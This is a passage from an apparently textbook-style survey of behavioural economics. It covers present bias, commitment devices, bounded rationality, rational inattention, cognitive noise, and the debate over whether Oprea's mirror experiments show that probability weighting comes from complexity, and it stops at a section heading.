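Laboratory experiments can measure present bias more directly, but most have used money, which is a poor test. The models are about when people enjoy or endure things, and people don't have to spend money on the day they get it. Someone who can borrow cheaply should take the larger, later payment and borrow against it, however much she craves immediate pleasure. Someone who doubts that the experimenter will pay next month also has a good reason to take the money now.

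Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, avoided these problems by using tedious work. Students at Berkeley transcribed blurred Greek letters and played parts of a Tetris game. In Week 1 they divided tasks between Weeks 2 and 3 at several exchange rates. At one rate, each task they moved out of Week 2 added one and a half tasks to Week 3. In Week 2, on the day some of the work was due, they divided the tasks again. The experimenters picked one of these decisions at random and had the students carry it out. Everyone who completed the study got $100 in Week 7, so pay gave them no reason to prefer one date over the other.

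The 80 students in the main sample initially assigned an average of 26.59 tasks to Week 2, but when the week came they cut this by 9%, to 24.12. The estimated β was 0.888, so work due immediately felt about 13% more burdensome than the same work later. In a parallel experiment on payments, β was 0.974. Students' present bias for money was almost uncorrelated with their present bias for work, with a correlation of −0.05.

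The experiment may still have underestimated present bias for work, because each decision had only a small chance of taking effect. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and found far greater present bias when they knew their choice would take effect. Certainty may therefore make an immediate outcome more tempting, much as it makes a sure 3,000 pounds more appealing.

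Cheung, Tymula and Wang combined 86 studies in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*. After correcting for selective reporting, they estimated β at 0.938 for money (95% interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). Present bias for effort was stronger than for money but weaker than for rewards such as food. In the earlier example, a person with a β of 0.938 would do the seven hours of work on 1 April as planned, because eight hours later would feel like 7.5. With a β of 0.750, the eight hours would feel like 6, and she would put the work off.

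The contrast between money and other rewards is less certain than those two averages suggest. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, examined 220 estimates from 28 articles that all had people divide a budget between two dates. They too found present bias on average, but the estimates varied widely, and researchers had modestly over-reported present bias. The kind of reward was the main source of the variation, but its effect weakened after correcting for selective reporting. Another experiment by Cheung and colleagues, with 697 low-income Chinese high-school students, found strong present bias for both money and food. The two measures were moderately correlated and predicted drinking and school performance. Perhaps money is a better test of present bias in people who can't easily borrow or save.

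### Demand for commitment

A sophisticated person may want to restrict her own later choices. With the film coupon, she would happily bind herself on the first Saturday to see the best film, because half of 13 is more than 3. Economists call such arrangements commitment devices, and savings clubs that lock money away until Christmas are another example. A naive person sees no need for such a device, and a person who discounts exponentially gains nothing from it. Demand for commitment therefore looks like good evidence that people have present bias and know they have it.

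In Week 4 of their experiment, Augenblick and colleagues let students choose whether an early plan or a later revision was more likely to take effect. When the choice was free, 59% chose commitment, favouring the early plan. As the theory predicts, these were mostly the students who had shown present bias over work in the first weeks. But 91% turned commitment down when it cost 25 cents, and 90% accepted it when flexibility cost 25 cents, so most students seem to have cared very little either way.

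In *Self-Control at Work* (Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, 2015), some workers chose contracts that cut their pay if they produced little and paid nothing extra if they produced a lot, and their output rose. Workers also put in more effort as payday approached. The same people tended to show both effects, and this link grew stronger with experience, which suggests that they were learning about their own self-control.

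Other evidence makes it harder to treat demand for commitment as a sign of self-knowledge. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered people contracts that penalised them if they didn't go to the gym often enough. Many accepted, and they exercised more as a result. But about half of those who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often. Hardly anyone could have good reason to want both, so much of the demand was probably random error. People who make such errors will sometimes accept a contract that leaves them slightly worse off. When a commitment device has no real benefit for most people, these errors can only make it look more popular than it is.

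Low demand for commitment is also hard to interpret. It could mean that people have little present bias, that they are naive about it, or that they value the freedom to change their plans. In an experiment on effort, the economist Matthew Gibson studied how people responded to information about their own past choices. The results ruled out present bias as the only source of inconsistency but were compatible with optimism. Someone who always expects to be less busy next week will keep putting work off, even if she gives no extra weight to the present, and she will see no reason to pay for commitment.

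### Whether impatience stays the same

A person can also abandon a plan because she has become less patient in general. Suppose someone today considers $95 now as good as $100 in two weeks, and $95 in two weeks as good as $100 in four, so she gives no extra weight to the present. If we offer her $92 in two weeks or $100 in four, she plans to wait for the $100. Two weeks later, she has become less patient and considers $90 now as good as $100 in two weeks, so she takes the $92. A researcher who saw only the plan and the reversal would mistake her lower patience for present bias.

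To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to ask the same people about both immediate and delayed choices on several occasions. Wiegand (2026) reports such an experiment in *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*. Over 12 weeks, students at the University of Oregon answered up to seven surveys in which they chose between tickets for an earlier and a later draw for $300. Of the 153 who started, 79 completed every survey.

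The choices of those 79 students, analysed in the usual way, gave a β of 0.97, a small but clear present bias. But within any one survey, the students were not significantly more impatient when the earlier draw was immediate than when it was two weeks away. They became less patient over the weeks, and the annual discount rate implied by their choices over eight-week delays rose from 23% in the first survey to 48% in the last. Changes in patience accounted for 72% of the inconsistency between what students chose in advance and what they chose when the time came.

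The average also combines opposite changes, since 59% of the students became less patient and 32% became more patient. Wiegand doesn't claim that people generally lose patience at this rate. The change may have been specific to these students and those months, which included final exams, or may have come from answering the same questions repeatedly. However, Wiegand cites a similar finding from a 2025 study by Harrison and colleagues. Many of its participants gave no extra weight to the present in the first of two surveys but were inconsistent by the second, because their preferences had shifted in between.

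These results cast more doubt on estimates of present bias for money than for effort. The prizes in Wiegand's experiment were chances of winning money, for which present bias tends to be weak. The Berkeley students could also have become less willing to work between Week 1 and Week 2, which would look like present bias. But a general change wouldn't explain why the students who cut their work were also the ones who later chose commitment.

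The cause of a reversal affects whether commitment would help. If a student puts off work only because she would have to do it now, a binding plan protects a preference that she held before and will probably hold again tomorrow. But if her priorities have changed permanently, the plan makes her do something she no longer wants.

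## Limits of attention, memory and computation

The smoker may light up after her morning coffee without weighing anything. If so, we can learn little about her beliefs or patience from that cigarette, because she used neither in choosing it.

Expected utility theory assumes that a person can list her options, foresee their outcomes and calculate their expected utilities. Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, argued in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that there was no evidence that people perform these computations when choices are at all complex. He wanted a theory of choice for people with limited information and computing power, an approach that became known as bounded rationality.

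### Settling for good enough

Simon's best-known proposal is that people "satisfice", meaning that they look for an option that is good enough and then stop. One of his examples is someone selling a house, who gets offers one at a time and has to accept or reject each before seeing the next. She could proceed like this:

1. Set an aspiration level, the lowest price that counts as satisfactory.
2. Consider the next offer.
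3. If it reaches the aspiration level, take it and stop.
4. If it doesn't, return to step 2, lowering the aspiration level if the search drags on.

A seller with an aspiration level of $15,000 will accept $16,000 even if the next buyer would have paid $19,000. She would take the larger sum if both offers were in front of her, so accepting the smaller one doesn't mean she prefers it.

Whether this is a good procedure depends on the cost of waiting. Suppose offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and waiting for each one costs the seller $1,250.

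| Lowest price she accepts | Average sale price | Average number of offers | Average left after waiting costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any | $15,000 | 1 | $13,750 |
| $15,000 | $17,500 | 2 | $15,000 |
| $18,000 | $19,000 | 5 | $12,750 |

At that cost, no aspiration level does better than $15,000. If each offer cost only $200, the best level would be $18,000. Satisficing can therefore be the best available policy, but only if the seller sets the right level, and finding it takes information about future offers that she may not have. Simon saw it as an advantage of his procedure that the seller doesn't have to estimate the cost of gathering more information.

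Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), described two ways to make a hard decision manageable. A manager can simplify the problem until she can compute the best answer to the simplified version, or keep more of the real problem and settle for a satisfactory answer. Simon also argued that market data rarely distinguish people who satisfice from people who maximise utility. For example, people generally buy less of a good when its price rises, which economists had cited as support for utility maximisation. But Gary Becker had shown that many other decision rules lead to the same result, because a higher price reduces what people can afford.

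### The cost of thinking

Simon didn't say how good a satisficing procedure had to be. A later approach, called resource-rational analysis, does. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths are among its main proponents. It treats a person as choosing among procedures for deciding, and scores each procedure h like this:

value of h = expected utility of the choices h leads to − cost of using h

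The best procedure is the one with the highest score, even if it sometimes leads to the wrong choice. For example, the walker with the original umbrella utilities and a 0.6 chance of rain gets 5 if she always takes the umbrella. If she first checks a perfect forecast, she takes the umbrella only on wet days and gets an average of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. Checking therefore gains her 2 units, and if the time and effort it takes reduce her utility by more than that, she should carry the umbrella every day without checking. An observer who assumed that she had seen the forecast would wrongly infer that she likes carrying an umbrella on dry days.

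The formula does not specify what the cost term measures. Ma and Woodford (2020), in *Multiple Conceptions of Resource-Rationality*, caution that resource-rational models are more diverse, and harder to unify, than Lieder and Griffiths's account might suggest. Some models limit the information a person takes in, while others limit how far ahead she looks or how much she remembers.

### Attention

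The theory of rational inattention, which the economist Christopher Sims introduced, puts a price on information. A person can learn as much as she likes about her options before choosing, but pays in proportion to how much she reduces her uncertainty. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that someone who makes the best of this trade-off chooses according to a modified softmax rule:

P(choose A) = p(A) × exp(U(A)/κ) / Σ p(B) × exp(U(B)/κ), where the sum runs over every available option B, including A

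κ is the price of information. p(A) is how often she chooses A overall, across all the situations she expects to face.

Suppose a driver has two routes home, taking the better one is worth 1 unit, and κ is 1. If each route is better on half of all days, p is a half for both and cancels out. She then picks the better route 73% of the time, as she would under the ordinary softmax rule with α = 1.

Suppose instead that the motorway is better on 70% of days. Checking the traffic so carefully is no longer worthwhile, and her best plan is to take the motorway 93% of the time. On days when the back road is better, she still takes the motorway 84% of the time. An observer who studied only those days and fitted the ordinary softmax rule would conclude that the motorway was better for her by 1.6 units, when it was worse by 1. If the motorway were better on more than about 73% of days, she would stop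 checking and always take it.

Her errors on those days are systematic, but they come from a policy that serves her well overall. An observer could also attribute them to habit or a fondness for motorways. One test is to give her the traffic report without her having to look it up. She should then change her route if the effort of checking was the reason for her errors.

### Planning and memory

Complete planning quickly becomes impossible. Simon estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a chess game could go in about 10^24 ways. He tried a satisficing search from two positions, in which he looked for a clearly winning position, found a move that seemed to lead there, and checked the opponent's replies. He had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play from each starting position.

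A person who stops planning too early can choose badly even in a small problem. Suppose a graduate is choosing between a sales job and a traineeship, each of which can lead to either of two posts in the second year. The numbers are utilities.

| First year | Second year | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales job: 3 | Stay in sales: 2 | 5 |
| Sales job: 3 | Move to another firm: 1 | 4 |
| Traineeship: 1 | Specialist post: 8 | 9 |
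| Traineeship: 1 | Office post: 0 | 1 |

If she looks only one year ahead, she compares 3 with 1 and takes the sales job. If she looks two years ahead, she compares 5 with 9 and takes the traineeship. An observer who sees her take the sales job and assumes that she planned both years could infer either that the specialist post is worth at most 4 to her or that she has an extreme present bias, with a β below a third. Telling her about the specialist post would help to distinguish these explanations from a failure to look ahead. She would switch if she hadn't looked that far, but not if she had already considered the post and discounted it.

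Deciding how far ahead to look is a hard problem. The graduate would gain 4 units by considering the second year, but she can't know that until she has considered it. A resource-rational model usually assumes that she has learned from similar decisions how much planning tends to help. This assumption is plausible for a chess player but less so for someone choosing her first career.

Memory limits can distort forecasts even when a person reasons well from what she remembers. Suppose a shop's daily sales vary randomly around a constant average. After ten days, the best forecast for tomorrow gives each day's sales a tenth of the weight. But if the owner's memory of the first nine days is so blurred that it is only as informative as one day's sales, she should give today's sales half the weight. If today's sales are 20 higher than usual, her forecast then rises by 10 instead of 2.

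Azeredo da Silveira, Sung and Woodford (2024), in *Optimally Imprecise Memory and Biased Forecasts*, worked out the best way to forecast with limited memory capacity. In their model too, people give recent news too much weight, and their forecasts never settle down however much they have seen. This matches laboratory evidence that people's forecasts overreact to news. In urn experiments, by contrast, people usually infer too little from evidence. Prat-Carrabin and Woodford (2024), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Inference from Sequential Data*, found both errors in one task. People underreacted after a few observations and overreacted after many, and a model in which they count observations imprecisely reproduced the pattern.

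### How noise becomes bias

Errors with no consistent direction average out, so it may seem that imprecise thinking couldn't produce a bias. But a person who knows that her impressions are imprecise has a good reason to correct for it, and the correction has a direction. The argument goes like this:

1. A person has to judge a quantity x, such as a probability.
2. Her mind represents it by a noisy signal s, which equals x on average but varies from one occasion to the next. This is cognitive noise.
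3. Before getting the signal, she has a prior expectation d, perhaps the typical value in problems of this kind.
4. Her best estimate combines the two, as λ × s + (1 − λ) × d. The weight λ is between 0 and 1, and is lower when the signal is noisier.
5. Since s equals x on average, her average estimate is λ × x + (1 − λ) × d.

If both the noise and her prior uncertainty are normally distributed, λ is the variance of the prior divided by the sum of the two variances. Her judgments shrink towards the prior, so with a prior of 50% and a λ of 0.7, she treats a 10% chance as 22% on average (0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50%) and a 90% chance as 78%.

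Like the diner who did better by assuming every restaurant was a 6, she accepts some bias to reduce the variance of her estimates. With a λ of 0.7, shrinking cuts the average squared error by 30% compared with taking each signal at face value, provided her prior fits the problems she meets.

Suppose her utility is proportional to money, so she has no taste for or against risk. She will still price a 10% chance of winning $25 at $5.50 on average, more than its expected value of $2.50, and a 90% chance at $19.50, less than its expected value of $22.50. If the $25 is a loss instead, she will pay too much to avoid a 10% chance of it and too little to avoid a 90% chance. Prospect theory describes this fourfold pattern with its weighting function.

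Shrinkage can also produce the common ratio effect. To a person who treats an 80% chance as 71%, an 80% chance of 4,000 pounds seems worth 2,840, so she takes a sure 3,000 instead, provided she recognises that it is certain. When both probabilities are divided by four, she treats 20% as 29% and 25% as 32.5%. A 20% chance of 4,000 then seems worth 1,160 and a 25% chance of 3,000 seems worth 975, so she chooses the chance of 4,000.

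Noise in how the mind represents amounts could also explain some risk aversion. *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2021) starts from the fact that people turn down small gambles too often for diminishing utility of wealth to explain. Suppose the mind represents money noisily on a logarithmic scale, and so shifts each amount 30% of the way along that scale towards a typical $10. It then treats $24 as about $18.50, and a 50% chance of $24 seems worth about $9.25. The person therefore takes a sure $10 instead, giving up $2 of expected value.

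*Individual Risk Attitudes Arise From Noise in Neurocognitive Magnitude Representations* (Barretto-García et al., 2023) tested this idea by measuring how precisely people represented numbers in a perceptual task. People with less precise representations, both in their answers and in brain scans, were more risk-averse in separate financial choices. This is good evidence because the measure of noise didn't come from the choices it was meant to explain.

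### Measuring uncertainty about one's own choice

Researchers can't observe cognitive noise directly, but they can ask people how sure they are. In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) ran experiments with more than 3,000 participants. In one, 500 people priced lottery tickets that paid between $15 and $25 with a stated probability. After naming a price, each person said how certain she was that the ticket's true value to her was within 50 cents of it. If she was 70% certain, her cognitive uncertainty was 30%. People reported some uncertainty for 83% of their prices.

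The more uncertain people were, the less they responded to the odds. When they reported no uncertainty, a ticket's average price rose by 7.3% of the prize for every 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of winning. At an uncertainty of 50%, it rose by about 4% of the prize. Uncertain people paid more for tickets that were unlikely to win and less for tickets that were almost certain to win, as shrinkage predicts.

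People judging which of two bags some coloured balls came from also responded less to the base rate when uncertainty was higher. Their sensitivity to it (the exponent d in Grether's formula) was 0.69 with no uncertainty and 0.43 at an uncertainty of 50%. So probability weighting and base-rate neglect, which economists usually model separately, may partly share a cause.

Enke and Graeber also made the problems harder without changing the odds, by replacing simple percentages with expressions such as (7 × 6/2 − 11)%. Cognitive uncertainty rose by 45% for lottery tickets and 48% for bags of balls, and responses became flatter in both tasks. This suggests that difficulty causes the insensitivity. It is also hard to reconcile with prospect theory, at least if γ is a fixed feature of a person's preferences, because a person's taste for risk should not change when the same odds are harder to calculate.

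These results don't identify the mental process behind them. Someone who answers at random 30% of the time, with those random answers averaging 50%, would also turn 10% into 22% on average. The measure also misses some of the insensitivity. Among people who reported no uncertainty, the median price showed essentially no probability weighting, but the average price still responded too weakly to the odds for someone who values money proportionally, so some people were apparently sure of prices that hardly depended on the odds.

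In *Measuring Choice Difficulty*, Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2026) proved that confidence, consistency and the quality of a person's choices need not go together. Suppose two insurance policies usually differ in value by $1, but one time in ten by $100 because of an exclusion in the small print. A shopper who compares only the prices might pick the better policy 95% of the time and lose an average of $5. Another, who reads only the small print and guesses when the small print is the same, picks the better policy 55% of the time but loses an average of 45 cents. The first shopper would rightly be more confident that she had the better policy, although she loses more on average.

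### Weak responses across many decisions

The link between uncertainty and weak responses also appears in many decisions other than gambles. In *Behavioral Attenuation*, Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2025) ran 31 experiments in which 8,200 participants made 89,000 decisions about matters such as saving, work, giving and voting. Each experiment varied one quantity that ought to matter, such as the wage or the interest rate. In 93% of the experiments, people who were less sure which decision was best for them responded less to that quantity. As uncertainty rose from 0% to 50%, the response weakened by an average of 33%.

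In eight of the experiments, the researchers knew the best answer, and people responded less than they should have. In the others, the best answer depended on each person's preferences, so cognitive uncertainty is the main evidence that people weren't simply indifferent. If a worker's best response to a higher wage is to do 30 more tasks, but she does only 20, an economist who assumes this is her best response will underestimate how much she cares about money.

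Enke and colleagues found that decisions were easier at "simple points". For example, it is difficult to decide how hard to work for a small wage, but obvious if the wage is zero. People reported little uncertainty near such points and responded more strongly to changes there. This could explain part of the diminishing sensitivity in prospect theory, where a change matters less the further it is from zero.

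The experiments are limited because each asked people to attend to one number in isolation. Follow-up experiments in which people compared several decisions side by side gave mixed results. Weak responses also can't explain framing effects, in which people respond too much to something that shouldn't matter.

### Why certainty and impossibility are different

Simple shrinkage mispredicts behaviour at the ends of the probability scale. With a prior of 50% and a λ of 0.7, a person would treat an impossible event as having a 15% chance and a certain one as having an 85% chance. People rarely make those errors, and the usual weighting function does not distort probabilities of 0 or 1.

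Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation of Probabilities*, argue that the mind represents probabilities more precisely near 0 and 1 than in the middle. This could produce probability weighting even without a prior that pulls towards 50%. Suppose the mind represents a probability by the logarithm of its odds, which spreads out values near the ends of the scale. A 5% chance becomes −2.94. If noise moves this up or down by 1 with equal probability, the person reads it as 12.5% or 1.9%. The upward error is larger, so the average estimate is 7.2%. Similarly, the average estimate is 92.8% for a 95% chance and 50% for a 50% chance.

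Tong and colleagues tested the idea on data from 86 people who had estimated what percentage of the dots in a display were a certain colour. A model that allowed any pattern of precision did better than one that assumed equal precision everywhere, and its estimated precision was highest near 0 and 1. The team found the same pattern in data on lottery prices and choices between gambles. Estimating dots involves no risk, so a taste for risk can't explain the distortion there. The weighting of probabilities in mirror tasks also suggests that the distortion doesn't depend on a taste for risk.

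That precision pattern is not fully independent support, because Tong and colleagues inferred it from the distorted answers it was supposed to explain. They also ran a new experiment in which the percentages clustered around two values. The estimated prior moved to match the clusters, while precision stayed highest near the ends of the scale. This result is harder to explain with a fixed weighting function, which does not depend on what someone has recently seen.

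The form of the noise is uncertain. Most of these models assume that errors are independent and follow a simple distribution. *Noise in Cognition* (2025) argues that most noise arises in the mind's computations, and that this noise is neither normally distributed nor independent from one judgment to the next.

### What kind of problem it is

Noise models explain why people respond too weakly to things that matter. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Theory of Reasoning and Choice*, offer a different explanation that also covers responses that are too strong. In their model, a person decides what kind of problem she faces by comparing it with problems she has solved before. The kind of problem she settles on determines which features she pays attention to, and she then picks the option that looks best on those features.

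Their main example is jam. In a plain jar on a supermarket shelf, the jam looks like a staple, so the shopper thinks about price. In a fancy jar on a wooden tasting board, the same jam reminds her of breakfast at home, so she thinks about quality. Suppose a better jam is worth 3 units more to her than an ordinary one and costs 2 units more. If she gives full attention to both quality and price, she should buy it. If the shelf makes her give quality only half its weight, the better jam seems worth only 1.5 units more but still costs 2 more, so she doesn't buy it. Her tastes and information are the same in both displays.

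The model treats probabilities similarly. For a risk with probability P and an attention weight a, the perceived probability is:

P^a / (P^a + (1 − P)^a)

When a is 1, she sees the true probability. When a is one half, a 1% chance that the jam is spoiled seems like 9%. Normally she may neglect this risk because she doesn't think about spoiled jam at all. After news reports of a few contaminated jars, she exaggerates it because she thinks about getting ill and pays little attention to how unlikely that is. A fixed weighting function can't account for her neglecting a risk at one time and exaggerating the same risk at another.

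Past experience also affects choices. A shopper who used to be poor is more likely to think of the jam as something to pay for, and to be put off by its price, than someone with the same income and tastes who was never poor. An observer comparing their purchases would probably conclude that their preferences differed.

The two accounts differ in the taxi problem, where the base rate is 15%, the witness is 80% reliable and the correct answer is 41%. If people shrink noisy judgments towards 50%, their answers should scatter around a value between 41% and 50%. If they see the problem as being about either the city's taxis or the witness, their answers should cluster at 15% and 80%. An even split between those clusters would average 47.5%, so we can't tell from the average alone which account is right. Bordalo and colleagues cite earlier experiments with balls and urns in which both individual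 answers and people's attention fell into two clusters. That favours the category account in those problems, although people in either cluster could also be noisy.

In *The Cognitive Turn in Behavioral Economics*, Enke (2024) lists five ways people simplify decisions, including noisy approximation and thinking in categories, and says that no single model yet combines them.

### Whether the right costs could explain anything

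A common objection to all resource-rational models is that they can make any behaviour look optimal, given a suitable assumption about how much effort thinking takes. If the smoker lights up against her considered preference, we can say that the effort of stopping to think would have been worse for her than the cigarette. If she stops to think the next day, we can say that thinking took less effort that day. Because this explanation fits whatever she does, we can't use it to predict her behaviour.

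*Behavioral Signatures of Cognitive Noise* (Oprea and Woodford, 2026) reviews the evidence for cognitive noise and describes the predictions that models of it add. If people allocate limited mental resources sensibly, their biases should change predictably with their experience and surroundings, including features of the surroundings that look irrelevant. For example, the model in *Risk Perception* (Netzer, Robson and colleagues, 2024) predicts that attitudes to risk will shift with time pressure and experience. A researcher can therefore estimate the limits in one setting and test those estimates in another.

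Some of these predictions have succeeded. In *Endogenous Precision of the Number Sense*, Prat-Carrabin and Woodford (2026) had people judge quantities drawn from narrower or wider ranges. If precision is limited and people spread it over the values they expect, their judgments should be less precise when the range is wider. Precision did fall as the range widened, but less than proportionally, and by different amounts in an estimation task and a comparison task. A model that weighs each task's rewards against the amount of neural activity required predicted both results.

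Rational inattention has had more trouble explaining how people respond to higher stakes. Under the theory, a driver who picks the better of two routes 73% of the time, when both look equally good beforehand, should pick it more than 99.9% of the time if the stakes rise tenfold. But when Enke and colleagues raised their incentives tenfold, people remained about as uncertain and responded about as weakly as before. Perhaps extra precision takes so much effort in those tasks that even ten times the reward doesn't justify it. Unless someone measures that effort separately, though, this defence is open to the original objection.

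## Telling a mistake from a preference

A ticket with a 10% chance of winning $25 pays $2.50 on average. A woman who buys one for $3.70 may enjoy long shots, in which case the extra $1.20 buys her something she wants, or she may only have misjudged what the ticket is worth. The seller doesn't need to know which, because she buys it either way. A friend who wants to help her does need to know, because the friend should explain the odds if she has misjudged the ticket but leave her alone if she enjoys long shots.

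Revealed preference can't distinguish mistakes from preferences, because it treats every choice as a preference. Kirby Nielsen, an economist who studies mistaken choices, told Caltech that it "sounds crazy" to tell a shopper who picks apples that she likes oranges more. The claim is more plausible if the shopper misread the labels.

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, call a choice improvable if someone with the same information, full knowledge of what the chooser wants and perfect ability to compute would have chosen differently for her. All mistakes are improvable in this sense, but so are some choices that aren't mistakes. A shopper who rounds prices to the nearest ten dollars may be making good use of her time, even though a friend with a calculator could do better for her.

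A person can make a mistake by misunderstanding her options, or by understanding them and still not picking the one she likes best. Bernheim and colleagues set aside a third possibility, that she wants the wrong things, because they doubt that any evidence could prove this. Suppose a critic says people drink too much soda because they care too little about their health. The evidence for such claims is often that drinkers have false beliefs about the risks or haven't thought about them. If a drinker knows all the risks and still prefers the soda, the critic has no factual error to correct.

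Calling a preference a mistake is also worse than overlooking a mistake, at least when someone will act on the diagnosis. The first error could lead a government to override a choice that a person meant to make, whereas an overlooked mistake may still show up in another test.

### Asking people to think again

The simplest test is to show people what is odd about their choices and ask whether they want to change them. When Maurice Allais presented his gambles to Leonard Savage in 1952, Savage made choices that violated an axiom of his own theory. He thought it over, changed his answer and concluded that he had corrected an error.

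In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would do the same. They gave each of 29 people an argument for the axiom if their choices had violated it, or against it if their choices had followed it, and then asked them to choose again. The most common response was still to violate the axiom. But the sample was small and the gambles were hypothetical.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked people about the axioms, with real money at stake. Participants could let a rule choose for them. For example, someone who selected transitivity and then chose A over B and B over C would get A over C. Participants selected the six axioms on offer about 85% of the time. They selected deliberately perverse versions, such as one that would give this person C over A, only about 10% of the time, so they weren't just agreeing to any rule.

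Participants then chose between gambles, and those who had selected an axiom as a rule they wanted to follow violated it about as often as those who hadn't. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them each conflict between their choices and an axiom they had selected, and let them change the choices, drop the axiom, do some of both or leave things as they were. People changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 13%. They left just over a third unresolved. These cases are hard to interpret because people apparently wanted both to follow a rule and to break it.

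Nielsen and Rehbeck count a violation as a mistake if the person would not keep it after understanding what the axiom and her choices imply. By that definition, nearly half of the violations were mistakes. The share was lower for the axiom violated in the Allais paradox. Of the people whose choices conflicted with that axiom, 34% changed their choices and 16% gave up the axiom.

Other experiments have been less favourable to the axioms. *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes* reports that participants selected the axioms less often than Nielsen and Rehbeck's did, and that those who violated an axiom were more likely to drop it than to revise their choice. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts Nielsen and Rehbeck's results with work by Humphrey and Kruse, whose participants often stuck with choices that violated the axioms and thought them reasonable.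 It adds that critics think Nielsen and Rehbeck's method may exaggerate the appeal of the axioms. That seems plausible, since it is easy to endorse an abstract rule before seeing a choice where following it means giving up a sure thing.

A revised choice isn't necessarily a better one either. In an online version of the experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people who did worse on puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem were more likely to revise their choices to follow the axiom. They may have chosen carelessly at first, or they may have deferred more readily to a rule that looked official.

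### Mirrors for risk

Another approach is to remove the thing that a person might have a taste for and see whether the odd behaviour remains. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, did this for risk. He asked people to put a dollar value on sets of 100 boxes, each containing some amount of money, under two payment rules:

- In a lottery, the experimenter opens one box at random and pays what is inside.
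- In a mirror, the experimenter opens every box, adds up the contents and pays the total divided by 100.

Suppose 10 of 100 boxes contain $25 each and the rest are empty. The lottery offers a 10% chance of $25, while the mirror pays the average of all the boxes, $2.50, for certain. Someone who likes long shots has a reason to value the lottery at $5, but for anyone who wants money, valuing the mirror at anything other than $2.50 is an error.

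The main experiment and its variations had 673 participants. They showed the fourfold pattern in both lotteries and mirrors, even though mirrors involve no probabilities. For example, they overpriced gains in 10 boxes and underpriced gains in 90. In the main experiment, the pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries.

People also showed something like loss aversion. If half the boxes take away $10 and half contain $12, the mirror pays a sure $1. People often preferred getting nothing to getting a small sure gain like this, as though they might lose the $10. This tendency was about 80% as strong as it was with lotteries.

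People who made larger errors in mirrors also tended to depart further from expected value in lotteries (correlation 0.68). If the classic pattern came purely from attitudes to risk, people would show it in lotteries but not in mirrors, yet only 14% of participants did so. Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from the difficulty of combining many amounts into one value. He doubts that arithmetic itself is the obstacle, because using four boxes instead of 100 made little difference. He suspects that people use a shortcut to avoid the effort of setting the problem up properly.

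Choices in mirrors and lotteries were less similar among university students who had more training and five times the stakes. For them, the fourfold pattern was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 54% as strong.

### Whether participants understood the mirrors

Uri Simonsohn, Daniel Banki, Robert Walatka and George Wu wrote a critique of the experiment, which Simonsohn described on the research blog Data Colada. They pointed out that 75% of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Some had probably mistaken the mirrors for lotteries. Among the 25% who made no errors, the median participant priced mirrors at expected value and lotteries roughly as prospect theory predicts.

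About 21% of participants also valued a clearly better prospect below a worse one, such as a 90% chance of $25 below a 10% chance of $25. In earlier studies, about 3% did so. Even among participants who made no comprehension errors, 12.4% did, a higher rate than in any of the earlier studies.

Confused or careless answers could create the fourfold pattern by themselves. Suppose 60% of participants correctly price a mirror that pays $2.50, and the other 40% pick amounts at random between $0 and $25. The random answers average $12.50, so the overall average is $6.50. For a mirror that pays $22.50, the average is $18.50. The group seems to overvalue the small payment and undervalue the large one, although nobody in it is weighting probabilities. Simonsohn calls this pull towards the middle of the scale regression to the mean. Careless answers could also explain the correlation between mirrors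 and lotteries, because a person who answers one set of questions carelessly will probably do the same with the other.

In a direct choice between $2.50 and a 10% chance of $25, random answers can only pull the result towards an even split, so they can't create a majority for the gamble. In Wu's experiment with such choices, people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones in lotteries but not in mirrors. The lottery results didn't fit prospect theory perfectly, since only about half of the participants took the 10% chance. But Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people made nearly identical choices in lotteries and mirrors.

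Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, objected to using medians. In every task he checked, the average mirror price among participants with no comprehension errors still departed from expected value in the direction prospect theory predicts. About 75% of these participants' errors went in that direction. The median doesn't reflect these errors, because it stays at the correct price as long as enough people get the answer exactly right. In the example with random answers, the median price for the $2.50 mirror is $2.50 even though 40% of people are guessing.

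The point about medians is fair, but the direction of the errors can't show whether people were guessing or using a shortcut. Someone who picks a price at random between $0 and $25 will overprice a $2.50 mirror nine times in ten, so most errors would go in the predicted direction either way.

Oprea also argued that the comprehension questions had taught people the rules. Participants had to correct each wrong answer before they could continue, and the error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half as they went on. Only 10% answered all three relevant mirror questions as if they had mistaken the mirror for a lottery. He thinks the total number of errors mostly measures how little effort people made, because people with more errors showed stronger patterns in lotteries as well as mirrors. Confusion about mirrors wouldn't explain the stronger patterns in lotteries.

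In a shorter response to the blog, Oprea added that what Simonsohn calls measurement error is what the mirrors were meant to detect. If people guess or take shortcuts when they value mirrors, they may do the same with lotteries. Simonsohn answers that this would apply to earlier research only if earlier participants had been about as confused, and the gap between 21% and 3% suggests they weren't.

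### What the mirrors say about prospect theory

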